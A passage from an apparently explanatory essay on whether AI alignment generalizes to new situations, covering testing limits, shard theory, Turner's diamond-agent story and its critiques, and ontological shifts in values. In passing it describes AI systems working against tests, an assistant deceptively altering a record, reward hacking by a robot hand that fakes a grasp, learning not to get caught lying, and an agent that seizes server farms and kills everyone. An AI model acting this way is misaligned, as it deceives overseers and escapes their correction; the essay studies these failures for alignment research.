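If an AI shows no failures in 3,000 independent tests on safe inputs, its failure rate on inputs of that type is, with 95% confidence, below about 0.1%. The calculation assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the tests, so it gives no bound for dangerous inputs, which come from a different source.

Carlsmith lists five things that make the step harder:

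- Developers may be unable to tell whether behavior is good even on safe inputs, for instance whether a complicated answer is honest.
- They may recognize bad behavior without being able to train it away.
- Some safe inputs are out of reach. Nobody can yet show an AI a world in which someone has really cured cancer, and tasks that take months are too slow to train on in bulk.
- The AI may be working against the tests.
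- Developers understand little of how the AI reaches its decisions.

Unlike ordinary novelty, a capability gain can make previously safe inputs dangerous. An AI that is very good at manipulation may be dangerous to talk to, and one that is very good at hacking may be dangerous to run on an ordinary computer. So developers can safely run fewer tests just as the AI gains options that need testing.

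Carlsmith sees reasons for hope about this step. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one. Engineers landed people on the moon without a series of failed landings to learn from. An AI also doesn't have to behave well on every conceivable input, only on the dangerous ones it will actually meet. And flaws in training might produce an AI that sometimes lies or cheats but would not try to take over the world.

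His own proposal is to get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, make sure it is not faking good behavior there, and then study how its behavior changes across comparable transitions that are safe to observe. Researchers can test an AI in far more situations than they could test a person. *Broadening the training set for alignment* suggests also training on the dangerous decisions themselves in hypothetical form, such as whether to evade human control or how to run the world given the chance. This could bring the training closer to the situations that matter, but the piece acknowledges that it could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system.

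### The case that alignment generalizes further

Pope expects alignment techniques to survive gains in capability, including fast ones. He sees two ways AI progress could suddenly speed up. AI systems could contribute to AI research, which they now do at the leading laboratories, or they could seek out training data that gives them new abilities.

For the first route, he pairs each of eight alignment techniques, such as training on human feedback, with each of eleven recent advances in capability, such as better use of computing power. He expects none of the advances to seriously disrupt any of the techniques. Developers might have to adjust some settings but would not have to start again. He makes an exception for methods that depend on a model's internal structure, and he recommends testing pairs chosen at random from the 88.

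This is a good test of whether alignment techniques fail when capabilities improve, but the advances on the list are mild. Many make training cheaper or more stable, and lower-precision arithmetic does not by itself give a model a new way to deceive. Mowshowitz similarly objects that techniques that work across systems of comparable ability may still fail on much more capable ones.

Pope considers the second route riskier, because a model's values depend more on its data than on its architecture, and a model that chooses its own data could drift in its values. He still thinks the risk is manageable, because training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it more likely to do similar things in similar situations. Like shard theory's own prediction, this argument does not settle whether a situation in which the model has much greater power is similar enough to those it was trained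 in.

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, Beren Millidge (2024) makes the bolder claim that Soares has the order backwards. His main reason is that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and many more people criticize than create. Young children know what they want long before they can get it. Byrnes illustrates the idea with a super-plague, which he firmly opposes even though he has no idea how to make one. If an AI can acquire such preferences, they will already cover abilities it does not yet have.

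Millidge finds the same pattern in machine learning. Developers often train a reward model, a network that scores outputs as human raters would, by adding a small component to a large language model. The component needs little training, presumably because the large model already represents most of what the component needs. Language models learn about human values from the enormous amount people write about them, but acting competently over long periods in the real world has proved much harder. Finally, a system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume that it is bad. This caution means missing some opportunities, but a system that is unsure how to achieve something has no equally simple rule to follow.

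These arguments make it likely that a capable AI will understand what people want. Soares does not deny this, and OpenMind's AI answered the moral questions correctly. But he doubts that this understanding will govern what the AI does. In shard terms, a system may have the concept of honesty without a shard attached to it. Millidge himself says he does not fully understand how to instill values in an agent that acts partly from learned habits. He also warns that a powerful agent that optimizes directly against a weaker reward model may find and exploit the model's errors.

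The rule about caution has a similar limit, because it works only if the system registers that it is unsure. When the toy assistant alters the record, its honesty shard does not respond to the action at all, so the shard registers no uncertainty.

### Is the system robustly motivated?

Byrnes traces much of the disagreement to different pictures of how the AI will work. Optimists tend to imagine an AI that people train on their preferences and continue to supervise. They can tell it what they think of its new ideas, and it can ask when it is unsure. Pessimists imagine an AI that generates ideas, selects the good ones and builds on them without outside help, as human civilization has done. Each round gives it new options and new ways of thinking, and nobody checks its values in between.

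Both sides could therefore be right about the system they have in mind. A robust motivation to be helpful can guide an AI through situations far beyond its abilities in training. Byrnes asks whether the AI's motivation is that robust, or whether it lasts only until the AI's options and concepts change.

He considers three grounds for optimism. One is that people will remain involved in every round. Most people used AI this way when he wrote, but he expects that to end because a system that can make progress without waiting for people is very valuable.

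Another possibility is that good motives will persist while the AI works alone. An AI working on protein folding would then use its inventiveness on proteins rather than on finding strange new ways to satisfy whatever other drives it gained in training. Byrnes thinks this is neither guaranteed nor doomed to fail, and says it depends on how the AI works. Soares is more pessimistic because he expects open-ended thinking to lead the AI to reflect on itself.

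The third is that developers can do better than Ev. She never got people to want genetic fitness as such, while developers can inspect a model's internals and try to give it the intended goal explicitly. Byrnes leans towards pessimism here too, mainly because the goal would have to survive repeated changes in the AI's concepts, and nobody has seen what such changes do to a goal. He mentions that developers could avoid the problem by giving AIs humanlike social and moral drives and accepting whatever they come to want, much as people entrust the future to their children.

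Experiments on current models bear on part of this. OpenAI found that training a model on beneficial traits improved its results on 44 evaluations unlike those in training. But in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effect of training on documents about aligned AI weakened as the tests became less like the training material. Byrnes would not consider either result decisive, because he held in 2025 that no public model could yet select and accumulate its own ideas to any significant degree.

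A commenter on his review replied that progress has been fairly gradual. If each model is only about 10% more capable than the last, techniques that work on one will probably work on the next, and developers can fix problems as they go. This is a reasonable hope, but fifty gains of 10% compound to a 117-fold gain, and developers can keep up with the repairs only if they can still test each new model safely and recognize its failures.

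## Can a value carry over because it is attached to an abstract concept?

Shard theorists' main reply to these worries is that shards attach to concepts, so a value can carry over to a new situation if the agent understands that situation through concepts it already has. Someone who cares about a friend still cares when the friend gets a new haircut, phones from abroad or is rumored to have been in an accident, without separate training for each case.

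The most detailed version of this reply is Turner's 2022 story about training an AI to make diamonds. He chose diamonds because they are much simpler than human values but still let him explore whether training can produce an intended value. In the story, the AI kills everyone, but Turner counts the outcome as a success because the AI then makes a great many diamonds. He says he made up many of the details and expects a lot of them to be wrong. He also thought language models were more likely to lead to general intelligence than the robot in his story.

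### How the agent comes to value diamonds

The story begins with a large network that is pretrained to predict images, text and other data, and then learns to imitate people acting in a simulation. The data contain more diamonds than usual, and some of the recorded people walk towards diamonds because they want them. Turner expects the network to form a concept of diamond, because the concept helps it predict both the stones and the people. He relies on the natural abstractions hypothesis, the conjecture that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts because those concepts reflect how the world is organized.

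Developers then put the network in control of a robot and reward it for approaching a diamond it can see. Turner expects the most direct adjustment to connect the network's existing concept of a diamond with its existing skill at approaching objects, giving roughly "if a diamond is nearby, approach it".

At this stage "approach gems" or "approach shiny things" would earn just as much reward. The developers therefore swap the diamond for other objects and penalize the agent for approaching those:

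| Object in front of the agent | Result of approaching | Proxy it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Reward | |
| Sapphire | Penalty | Approach gems |
| White shiny object | Penalty | Approach shiny things |
| Small object | Penalty | Approach small things |
| Five chairs | Penalty | Approach any object |

Turner imagined between 50 and 1,000 such trials. Developers could also check which internal features a diamond activates and keep changing the scenes until only the diamond feature separates the rewarded cases from the rest. Charles Foster, who gave feedback on the story, suggested putting a label reading "diamond" under the stone. This should activate the concept more strongly and make the adjustment more likely to involve it.

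The timing matters because the agent does not yet know it is being trained. It can't secretly prefer sapphires and approach diamonds only to protect that preference, so the trials change its real dispositions. Turner also thinks researchers can check these early stages in existing networks. Pope pointed him to experiments in which networks of different designs learned the examples in standard classification benchmarks in a similar order, and stronger networks went on to learn more of them. That gives some reason to expect early training to look alike in small and large systems, though the pattern disappeared on artificial datasets that the same researchers built.

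The next step makes the agent want more diamonds instead of being content with a few. Developers let it choose between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five, and they reward it for choosing the gamble, which yields 2.5 diamonds on average. Turner notes that this may also make the agent care somewhat about reward itself.

Finally, the developers widen the curriculum. The agent plays simulated chess against increasingly strong opponents, solves increasingly hard mazes, and finds a diamond and a reward at the end of every task. When the agent expects a diamond at the end of a task, its diamond shard is active from the start, so the reward strengthens that shard along with any newer influences that help with that kind of task. Because rewards for every kind of task strengthen the diamond shard, Turner expects it to eventually activate in most situations.

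By then the agent also has shards for gaining power and playing games, and a weak one for human approval. It later begins to reason about its own values, and its shards settle on a common policy in what Turner calls a "values handshake".

### Why no exact definition is supposed to be necessary

A written definition of a diamond would have to specify how pure the stone must be and which arrangements of atoms count. An agent that searches for whatever scores highest under the definition could exploit any loophole. Turner thinks his agent avoids this problem because the more strongly a scene activates its diamond concept, the more strongly its shard pushes it to approach. The agent therefore heads for typical diamonds and is drawn only weakly towards doubtful ones. Turner observes that people also come to value diamonds without anyone settling the doubtful cases for them.

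The concept may still contain errors. Turner supposes that it activates very strongly for diamond-shaped formations of bacteria on the third Tuesday of the year. An agent that wanted the strongest possible activation would start growing bacteria. Turner's agent wants diamonds, and its world model predicts that this plan would produce bacteria, so it has no reason to pursue it. Similarly, someone who wants to spend time with friends doesn't look for the daydream that would best convince them they were with friends. Turner allows that an agent might make such errors by accident to a small extent, and he had not worked out a general rule for which plans it would avoid.

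This defense works when the rest of the agent's knowledge exposes the error. It fails when the same error affects both the concept and the world model, as when a jeweler who seems reputable sells a fake. Even then, being fooled differs from having the wrong value. A buyer who wanted diamonds will be upset to learn that the stone is glass, while a buyer who only wanted something that looks like a diamond may not mind. So one way to find out what an agent values is to let it discover the deception and see how it responds.

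### Whether further reward keeps the concept in use

While the agent solves mazes and plays chess, its world model keeps developing, and the agent may form new concepts that guide action as well as "diamond" or better. Turner gives two reasons why these would not replace the diamond concept, which has what he calls "job security". First, credit assignment strengthens the computations that contributed to a rewarded decision, and in this story the diamond concept did contribute. Second, once the diamond concept already leads to reward, a new concept can improve little on it and so gets little training.

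One commenter doubted that a value would carry over this way, and modeled each shard's influence as its activation in a context multiplied by its preferences there. When a new kind of maze comes up, training can improve the diamond shard's preferences for mazes, but it can also lower the shard's activation in mazes and let a new shard, unrelated to diamonds, take over. If that happens in enough contexts, the diamond shard may lose all its influence. Turner replied that some loss is acceptable and that the question is how much. He argued that people who take up a hobby don't lose their other important values, and that an agent that cares about games as well as diamonds will still make diamonds.

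This is a good answer for diamonds, because an agent that forgets about diamonds while playing chess can make them afterwards. It is less reassuring for honesty, because a single lapse can do lasting damage.

Another commenter pointed out that the argument depends on early learning shaping later learning. They suspected that this effect shrinks as networks grow, because each update becomes smaller and may strengthen every computation that would have helped instead of extending the one that came first. Larger networks usually train on more data, which might restore the effect. The commenter still found it "too good to be true" that the quirks of network training would be just what alignment needs. Turner replied that effective learning methods may well have convenient properties, as some people's learning seems to, but neither of them had a measurement to settle the question.

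Continued reward also has a drawback. Byrnes, in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), distinguishes learning about the world from learning what to want. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes a person's beliefs but not their desires, whereas enjoying a new activity makes them want to do it again. The longer an AI's desires keep adjusting to reward, the more closely they match the reward that developers give, including its mistakes. Stopping the adjustment avoids this, but the AI must then extend its existing concepts to unfamiliar cases without correction. Byrnes regards both as serious problems and has no neat solution.

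Byrnes thinks human compassion partly escapes the dilemma because the brain updates it only at certain times. In his account, a system in the brain learns to detect other people from faces, voices and touch. It stops updating when nobody is there, but still responds to thoughts about people. He imagines a supernatural being that offers his spouse a bubble tea if he lets it destroy a planet of peaceful aliens. He would refuse, although he has never met an alien and these might have no faces and communicate by gurgling. If he is right about the mechanism, a value learned in the presence of people can extend to creatures he knows only as an idea. An AI that loses reward only when someone catches it breaking a rule lacks this protection, because it learns from every unnoticed violation that breaking rules is to its advantage.

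### Will training attach the value to diamonds?

Soares expected Turner's training to make the agent want glittering things, want stones cut in a certain style, or want to be close to diamonds, rather than want diamonds to exist. Turner asked why the agent would have these desires instead of a desire for diamonds, rather than both. He agreed that the diamond shard might fail to form properly and called this one of his main worries, but he thought fairly simple measures would probably be enough.

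Soares and Turner disagree partly about what would count as success. Researchers at MIRI posed the diamond problem as a test of whether anyone could build a mind that reliably pursues one simple objective. In *What I mean by alignment is in large part about making*, Soares complains that people respond to it with training that might make an AI "care a little about diamonds in some contexts". Turner replied that he never set out to build a diamond maximizer. He considers such an agent unnatural and a poor goal, and would be satisfied with an AI that makes a great many diamonds among other things.

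Soares's point about closeness applies under either standard. The contrast cases vary the object in front of the agent, but the agent is only ever rewarded for approaching an object. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, noted that the agent in the story is never rewarded for causing more diamonds to exist. It might want to be surrounded by diamonds and never think of making any, or it might even dislike diamonds that are far away. Wentworth suggested rewarding the agent directly for making diamonds. Turner agreed that developers could add this, but he expected an agent that wanted to acquire diamonds to want to make them anyway. He used himself as an example, since he would like to see Dyson swarms, vast fleets of solar collectors around a star, although nobody has ever rewarded him for building one.

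The Dyson swarm is a good example of a value applying to something new, but we can't tell from it which value will do so. "More diamonds near me" and "more diamonds in existence" both extend easily to new situations, where they lead to different choices. Developers can separate them only if they think of the difference while designing the trials. A commenter similarly worried that simulation might produce an agent that values simulated diamonds instead of real ones.

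### What mistaken rewards would teach

Wentworth considered imperfect labels the fatal flaw in the story. The people who give reward will sometimes make mistakes, and an agent that learns what they reward will get more reward than one that learns what they meant to reward. He therefore expected training to strengthen a shard for the labelling process more than the diamond shard.

Pope replied that hidden causes of this kind are hard to infer. People don't discover their own reward circuitry by noticing what feels good. They have to read neuroscience to learn about it, and even neuroscientists don't usually devote themselves to stimulating it. A network trained on a few odd labels is more likely to memorize them than to learn the process that produced them.

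Wentworth partly accepted this but argued that the agent need not understand the whole process, as long as the mistakes have a simple pattern. In one experiment, people rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball, and the hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. Similarly, real diamonds and the fakes that most people mistake for them could form one natural category, since both turn up in the same kinds of jewelry.

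The damage from such mistakes depends on how shards gain influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training contains 50 real diamonds, 40 glittering objects that are obviously not diamonds, and 10 fakes that fool the trainer. The trainer rewards the agent for approaching the diamonds and the fakes, and penalizes it for approaching the other objects. A shard's influence might grow in proportion to the number of cases it gets right by the trainer's standard. Wentworth expected exponential growth, which the last column represents by doubling a shard's influence for each correct case.

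| What the shard favors approaching | Cases right by the trainer's standard | Share of influence, proportional growth | Share of influence, exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything that passes for a diamond | 100 | 40% | 99.9% |
| Real diamonds | 90 | 36% | 0.1% |
| Anything that glitters | 60 | 24% | almost none |

Under exponential growth, the 40 obvious cases practically eliminate the shard for glitter. But they do nothing to separate real diamonds from good fakes, so ten mistakes are enough for the shard for lookalikes to dominate the diamond shard. Under proportional growth, the same mistakes leave the diamond shard with more than a third of the influence. Turner favored something like proportional growth for mistakes of this kind. He also thought a fatal result unlikely because many later rewards, such as those for collecting diamonds in video games, would not specially favor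 the shard for lookalikes. Wentworth later said that several assumptions other than exponential growth would also lead to his conclusion.

The calculation assumes that the agent can tell the fakes from the diamonds. If it can't, the diamond shard also favors approaching the fakes and earns the same reward, so the trainer's mistakes give the lookalike shard no advantage. Mislabelled fakes therefore do the most harm once the agent can spot fakes that its trainer misses. This supports Turner's plan of attaching the value while the agent is still weak, but the later rewards, meant to keep the concept in use, become riskier as the agent gets better at spotting fakes.

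Pope expected training to produce both kinds of shard, along with many others for slightly different ideas of what a diamond is. The result might be an agent that prefers cut, polished stones to rough ones, which is harmless. Turner thought having more shards made it more likely that at least one would match the value he intended. Wentworth doubted that having more shards helps much if every shard is an imperfect proxy, because an object that wrongly satisfies one will probably satisfy many. For example, a convincing fake satisfies the shards for glitter, clear stones and expensive jewelry.

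A commenter also objected that there might be too many natural concepts. If there are only a few, rewards that point in roughly the right direction will lead the agent to the nearest one, which is probably the intended one. If there are many, almost any set of rewards will lead to some natural concept, with no particular reason for it to be the intended one. A value could also drift in small steps between neighboring concepts, much as a person's political views can shift with the surrounding culture without inner conflict.

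Turner asked which difficult situations the trainers would have to reward correctly for the diamond agent to generalize well. His broader point was that they need to be right only about the situations that come up in training, not about every plan the agent might imagine. Wentworth's objection does not undermine this advantage of Turner's approach. But there are more concepts similar to human values than to diamonds, and Turner expected it to be harder to explain how training would instill human values.

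In the case of honesty, Byrnes doubts that "don't be misleading" is a simpler lesson than "don't get caught being misleading". Both require the AI to model what the other person believes, and he thinks it would learn the second one first, because people get annoyed right when they catch a lie. A trainer can easily put a sapphire in front of an agent as a contrast case and penalize it. But the matching case for honesty is a lie that would fool the trainer, who can penalize it only by learning of it some other way, such as by having planted the relevant facts beforehand.

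### The spiders in the haunted house

Even if the value attaches to the right concept, it has to influence plans, including plans for situations the agent has never been in. Foster and Thane Ruthenis, who also writes on alignment, argued about how this happens, using the example of a person who dislikes spiders and bets that they can spend a night in a haunted house.

In Ruthenis's version, the person never imagines the night of the haunted-house bet in any detail, so they don't think of spiders. They have never done anything like this before, so experience hasn't linked such plans to their aversion to spiders. The aversion isn't triggered until they wake up with a spider on their nose. Only then can reward learning extend it to future haunted-house bets.

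Ruthenis concluded that shards are slow to extend to new cases on their own. He thought the aversion could oppose a plan only if it recognized that form of plan and that kind of spider, possibly an exotic one. The person would also have to foresee the plan's consequences in enough detail for spiders to appear in them. He thought mature minds do better because a general planner studies the shards. It notices when the aversion activates, infers that its purpose is to avoid spiders, and adopts "no spiders" as an explicit rule. From then on, the person checks plans for spiders before committing to them. They reason that old houses usually have some and turn down the bet.

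Foster thought the aversion needed much less than this, because past experience has already connected it to the concept of a spider. Seeing a spider, remembering one or imagining one in a plan can all activate that concept, and the species doesn't matter as long as the person recognizes it as a spider. Foster gave the example of someone who values diamonds and thinks of robbing a jewelry store. "Jewelry" partly activates related concepts such as "expensive" and "diamond", and these activate the diamond shard, though more weakly than seeing a diamond would. The shard then makes the person more likely to continue that line of thought. If the thought turns out better than expected, the brain immediately strengthens the connections that led to it, even without an actual robbery.

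On this view, a plan is a series of ordinary steps of thought, and at each step the active shards influence which thought comes next. There is no separate planner to take over from the shards. Foster compared planning to the way a language model writes, where each output becomes part of the next input. He accepted that a person can acquire a habit of checking plans for spiders. But without an aversion to spiders, the person would only notice that a plan involves them and carry on with it.

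Ruthenis answered with the example of someone who feels sick and orders a cake for next week. The thought of cake disgusts them now, but they know they will want it by then, so they can serve a desire that is not currently active. He took this as evidence for some higher-level part of the mind that plans around the shards, though he admitted he wasn't sure how it would work or why it would develop. Foster could say that other shards, such as one for being a sensible person, lead them to order the cake, so the example is consistent with both explanations.

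Foster accepted Ruthenis's requirement about foresight, which matters more for new situations than their disagreement. If the person doesn't think about whether the plan involves spiders, the aversion can't affect the decision.

The toy model from earlier sections, again with invented numbers, shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose taking the bet scores 2 and staying home scores 1, and the aversion subtracts 3 from the bet if the person thinks of spiders. The person then takes the bet 12% of the time when they think of spiders and 73% of the time when they don't. If spiders come to mind on one occasion in ten, the overall rate is 67%. Doubling the aversion lowers it only to 66%. If the aversion stays at its original strength but a habit of checking brings spiders to mind on nine occasions in ten, the rate falls to 18%.

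So Ruthenis is right that an explicit rule can be very useful, even if Foster is right that it works through the old aversion. The rule helps by bringing the concept to mind when it matters. But it can fail, since the person has to remember to apply it and know that old houses tend to have spiders.

### How far the reply reaches

If Foster's account is correct, it answers the simplest version of the worry about new situations, because a value can carry over to any case that the agent represents with the same concept, such as an unfamiliar spider in an attic the person has only imagined. Turner relies on this when he argues that his agent could plan to seize server farms without ever having been rewarded for it.

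The reply assumes that training attached the value to the right concept, and that the concept becomes active when the agent makes its choice. An assistant may understand deception and still not think of the separate steps of altering a record as deceptive. Its honesty shard would then stay inactive for the same reason as the aversion to spiders. A habit of asking "would this mislead anyone?" before finishing a task could help, if the assistant answers honestly and the answer affects what it does. Attaching a value to a concept also doesn't make the value stronger, so other shards can still outweigh it.

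Evidence from current models supports the first step of Turner's story better than the later ones. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, points out that pretraining on human writing gives models concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early. For most of human history, by contrast, natural selection could not attach a desire to the concept of genetic fitness, because nobody had that concept. Carlsmith thinks honesty and helpfulness are more likely to shape a model's motives because the model has these concepts early.

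Carlsmith adds that researchers who look inside networks often find representations that people can understand, and that quite basic training has given models good dispositions that extend fairly well to new inputs. He warns of strong selection effects in the evidence about representations. Researchers are indeed more likely to notice and report features that make sense to them. He also finds it plausible that the motives of current models would look strange if people really understood them, but he doesn't think this has to be disastrous. Image classifiers make some mistakes no person would, yet they are reliable enough for many uses, including on images unlike their training data. But strange motives would make it harder to predict how a model will behave in a new case, and Turner's reply was meant to make such predictions easier.

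Finding a readable concept inside a network does not show that a value is attached to it, as the sentence classifiers in the first section illustrate. To show that one concept guides decisions in many contexts, researchers would have to alter its representation and see whether behavior changes accordingly in each one. Turner and others later tried this approach on a small network trained to solve mazes.

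## Do values survive a change in how the system understands the world?

In Turner's diamond story, the agent keeps its concept of a diamond as it learns. But learning can also remove a concept or split it. Physicists once explained light with the ether, a medium thought to fill all space, and later concluded that it did not exist. An agent that valued the ether would then have nothing left to value. Honor once seemed to be a single quality, but people have since divided it into several more specific ideas. An agent that valued honor would have to pick one of these or balance them.

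An agent's ontology is the set of basic concepts it uses to describe the world, and an ontological shift is a change in those concepts. Unlike a distribution shift, an ontological shift happens inside the agent and can occur in familiar surroundings, such as when the agent reads a physics textbook.

### Translating an old goal into new concepts

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc imagined an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so it can no longer use its goal to rank the states it foresees. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. An agent that valued only its own sensor readings would avoid the crisis, because those stay the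 same when the model changes. He rejected this solution because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and the agent might manipulate its readings.

His own method translates the goal. Let *U* give the utility of each state in the old model, and let *φ(o | n)* be the probability that new state *n* corresponds to old state *o*. The utility of a new state is then the average

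U′(n) = Σₒ φ(o | n) U(o).

For example, suppose the old model has two states, "warm" with utility 1 and "cold" with utility 0. The new model describes a room by whether its particles are fast, medium or slow, and these correspond to "warm" with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The utility of fast particles is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and the same calculation gives 0.5 for medium and 0.1 for slow. The agent can now plan again, although neither "warm" nor "cold" appears in its new model.

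To find φ, de Blanc looks for two translations between the old and new models, one in each direction, that make the models as interchangeable as possible. The agent can predict the result of an action by translating its present state into the old model, predicting the result there and translating it back. If the translations are good, this result and the predicted sensor readings match those the new model predicts directly. The same must hold when the old model's predictions are made through the new one. De Blanc adds up the disagreements and searches for the translations that minimize the total.

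He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best translation found in ten runs matched the new ends with the old ends and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old inner squares. The right end kept its utility of 1 and every other square got 0, which is what most people would expect. If the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, the result would have been less obvious, with a utility of 1 for the fourth of the five squares and about 0.5 for the middle one.

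De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states and takes too long to compute for large ones. The search also produced different translations depending on where it started.

### Which translation is right?

A translation can preserve an agent's predictions without preserving what its designers cared about. Suppose that, while the agent used its old model, the particles in the room were almost always medium or slow. Two translations could then agree on everything the agent has experienced:

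| State of the room | Utility if "warm" meant particle speed | Utility if "warm" meant comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Fast particles | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Medium particles | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow particles | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With the first translation, the agent heats the room until the particles are fast, while with the second it stops when they reach medium speed. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong, who formerly worked on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes a similar point about the real concept of temperature. He says the old idea of hot and cold has two direct descendants: the quantity physicists define through energy and entropy, and the way heat feels to people.

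Taking an average also involves a choice. A probability of 0.5 could mean that a medium room is warm half the time or that it is lukewarm. Someone who wants a hot bath may see no value in a lukewarm one.

For some concepts, though, translation is guaranteed to work. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden concepts. They prove that Alice can be sure Bob's concepts determine hers, whatever his are, only if hers meets two conditions:

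- Mediation: given the concept, separate parts of the world provide no further information about each other.
- Redundancy: each part is enough by itself to work out the concept.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. Alice can work out the temperature from any sizable chunk of the gas, and once she knows it, she can't learn anything more about one chunk from the details of another. Redundancy is necessary because Bob might use a full description of a single chunk as his concept, and Alice's concept has to be recoverable from his. The result also holds approximately when a concept nearly meets the conditions.

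So an agent that valued the physicist's temperature could probably find it again in any good model of the gas. Comfort is harder to recover because it also depends on who is in the room and what they are wearing, which can't be inferred from any chunk of gas. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree in their predictions, whereas scientific discoveries often change them. And it shows only that the new model contains the information needed to reconstruct the old concept, not that the agent's value would attach to the reconstruction. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) similarly concludes that, for a broad class of models, agreement on observed cases carries over to new ones only under further assumptions about how the observed and new cases are related.

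### Learners with more than one ontology

De Blanc's agent has a single ontology and replaces it with another. Pope thinks real learners never work like this, because they have many ontologies and use different ones in different situations. A child knows her grandmother as a face, as a voice on the phone and as a girl in family stories, and her affection has to apply to all of these. She therefore learns to carry it from one description to another long before she hears that people consist of cells. The cell description is then one more among many, and she will rarely use it, because thinking of someone as a heap of cells seldom helps. Pope doubts that evolution did anything special to make people robust in this way, and expects many kinds of learning process to produce the same result.

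Pope's account explains well why studying physics rarely changes whom anyone loves. It also has to allow for the loss of faith in God, which can change a great deal, including how people spend their time, which rules they follow and what they hope for.

Whether values survive a change in understanding does not depend on how fundamental the change is. Quantum mechanics replaces more basic concepts than a loss of faith does, but it disturbs people's values less. A woman who discovers that her fiancé is a con man may stop loving him, even though her ontology has not changed at all.

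A better explanation is that physics describes what a friend is made of without implying that the friend doesn't exist. Someone who loses their faith, by contrast, still has the concept of God but no longer believes that God exists. A hymn or a church may still activate a value such as pleasing God, but the person can no longer expect any plan to satisfy it. Strictly speaking, this is a change of belief more than a change of concepts. It suggests that a value is more vulnerable when someone learns that its object does not exist than when they learn what the object is made of.

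Faith also supports many other goals. In the discussion where Pope replied, another participant suggested that people in a crisis of faith mostly lose goals that served some further purpose, and recover by identifying the more fundamental ones. Shard theory makes a similar prediction. Someone who gave to charity only to please God would probably stop, but someone who had also enjoyed helping people would have a shard attached to people in need that does not depend on God's existence. Researchers could test this by comparing which habits former believers keep, provided they established beforehand what had rewarded each habit.

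The two cases also differ in whether the old concept remains useful. A physicist still needs the concept of a friend to choose a birthday present, but an atheist has little use for God in predicting events. Pope's reply depends on an AI continuing to use concepts such as "person" regularly, and Armstrong warns that an AI might come to model the world without "humans" or "money". Scientists could discard the life force once it stopped helping them explain anything, but an agent that is supposed to prevent suffering cannot discard "suffering" for that reason.

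A system seems unlikely to replace all its broad concepts with a description of atoms, since predicting a conversation that way would take far too much computation. Even a very capable system will need broader concepts, but they may not be the ones people use. If a system predicts people's behavior best by sorting them into thousands of types, a value attached to "person" might rarely be activated. Practice in moving between ontologies helps most when the new ontology resembles those the system practiced on.

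### What is "near" for a robot on a server farm?

Turner left a related question open in his diamond story. One of his agent's values is being near diamonds. The agent at first thinks of itself as a robot and later learns that it runs on computers spread across a server farm. Turner asked whether the value would still activate properly, and expected that more thinking would resolve the question.

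In this case the agent's concept of a diamond stays intact, but its concept of itself splits. If "near me" now means near the robot body, the agent would go on collecting diamonds around it. If it means near the servers, the agent would have diamonds delivered to a data center. Or neither might activate the value, and the agent would ignore a diamond right in front of its camera. Pope's reply is weaker here, because if the agent's body, camera and apparent self were always in the same place during training, it had no practice in telling them apart. Training it to operate several robots from a distance might give it that practice.

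Turner's agent would still make diamonds, since it also separately values acquiring them. The problem is more serious for values that are essentially about the agent's own conduct. Suppose an assistant has learned not to lie itself, and then finds out that a thousand copies of it are working on the same project. It might or might not treat another copy's lie as its own. The assistant would learn from a better world model exactly how the copies are related, but not whether its honesty should extend to all of them.

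### Armstrong's program of concept extrapolation

Armstrong uses "model splintering" for the breakdown of the concepts behind a goal, and "concept extrapolation" for an agent's extension of those concepts to the new conditions. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023), an introduction to the program, calls the process value extrapolation when the concept is a value or a goal. Armstrong sees these changes as a continuum. At one end, a car is obviously still a car after someone paints it a new color. At the other, the air and fire of ancient Greek physics have no real successors. In between, the statement that all men are created equal eventually led to votes for women, which Armstrong considers a successful extrapolation, though its writers did not have this in mind.

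His toy formalism describes a world model by a set of features *F* and a probability distribution *Q* over their values. A new model has its own features *F′* and distribution *Q′*, and a translation connects the two sets of features. To compare the models, one translates the new model's predictions into the old features and checks whether they match *Q*.

Armstrong's example is a gas. The old features are pressure, volume and temperature, related by the ideal gas law, and the new model consists of atoms bouncing around. The new model adds detail, and if its predictions, translated into the old features, don't match the old law, it also exposes an error in that law. For one mole of gas in a one-liter container at 300 kelvin, the ideal gas law predicts a pressure of 24.6 atmospheres whatever the gas is. The van der Waals equation, which allows for differences between molecules, gives a little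 over 24 for nitrogen and about 22 for carbon dioxide, so "a liter of gas" splinters into several cases.

An agent with a goal *V* defined on *F* also needs a new goal *V′* defined on *F′*. Pressure gauge readings can show that *Q′* is better than *Q*, but no measurement can show that *V′* is the right successor to *V*. Armstrong says the formalism can express any ontological change, which makes him unsure that it is useful except as an aid to thinking. One can easily construct examples in it where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails, so he turned to experiments.

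His approach is to generate several candidate extrapolations and then choose among them. One test uses pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". A system trained on these could be responding to the faces or to the words. When it later sees unlabeled pictures in which the face and the word don't match, it should produce both candidates, one based on faces and one based on words. It needs these new pictures because even a simple image contains hundreds of features that might not always occur together, and the system has to learn which ones don't.

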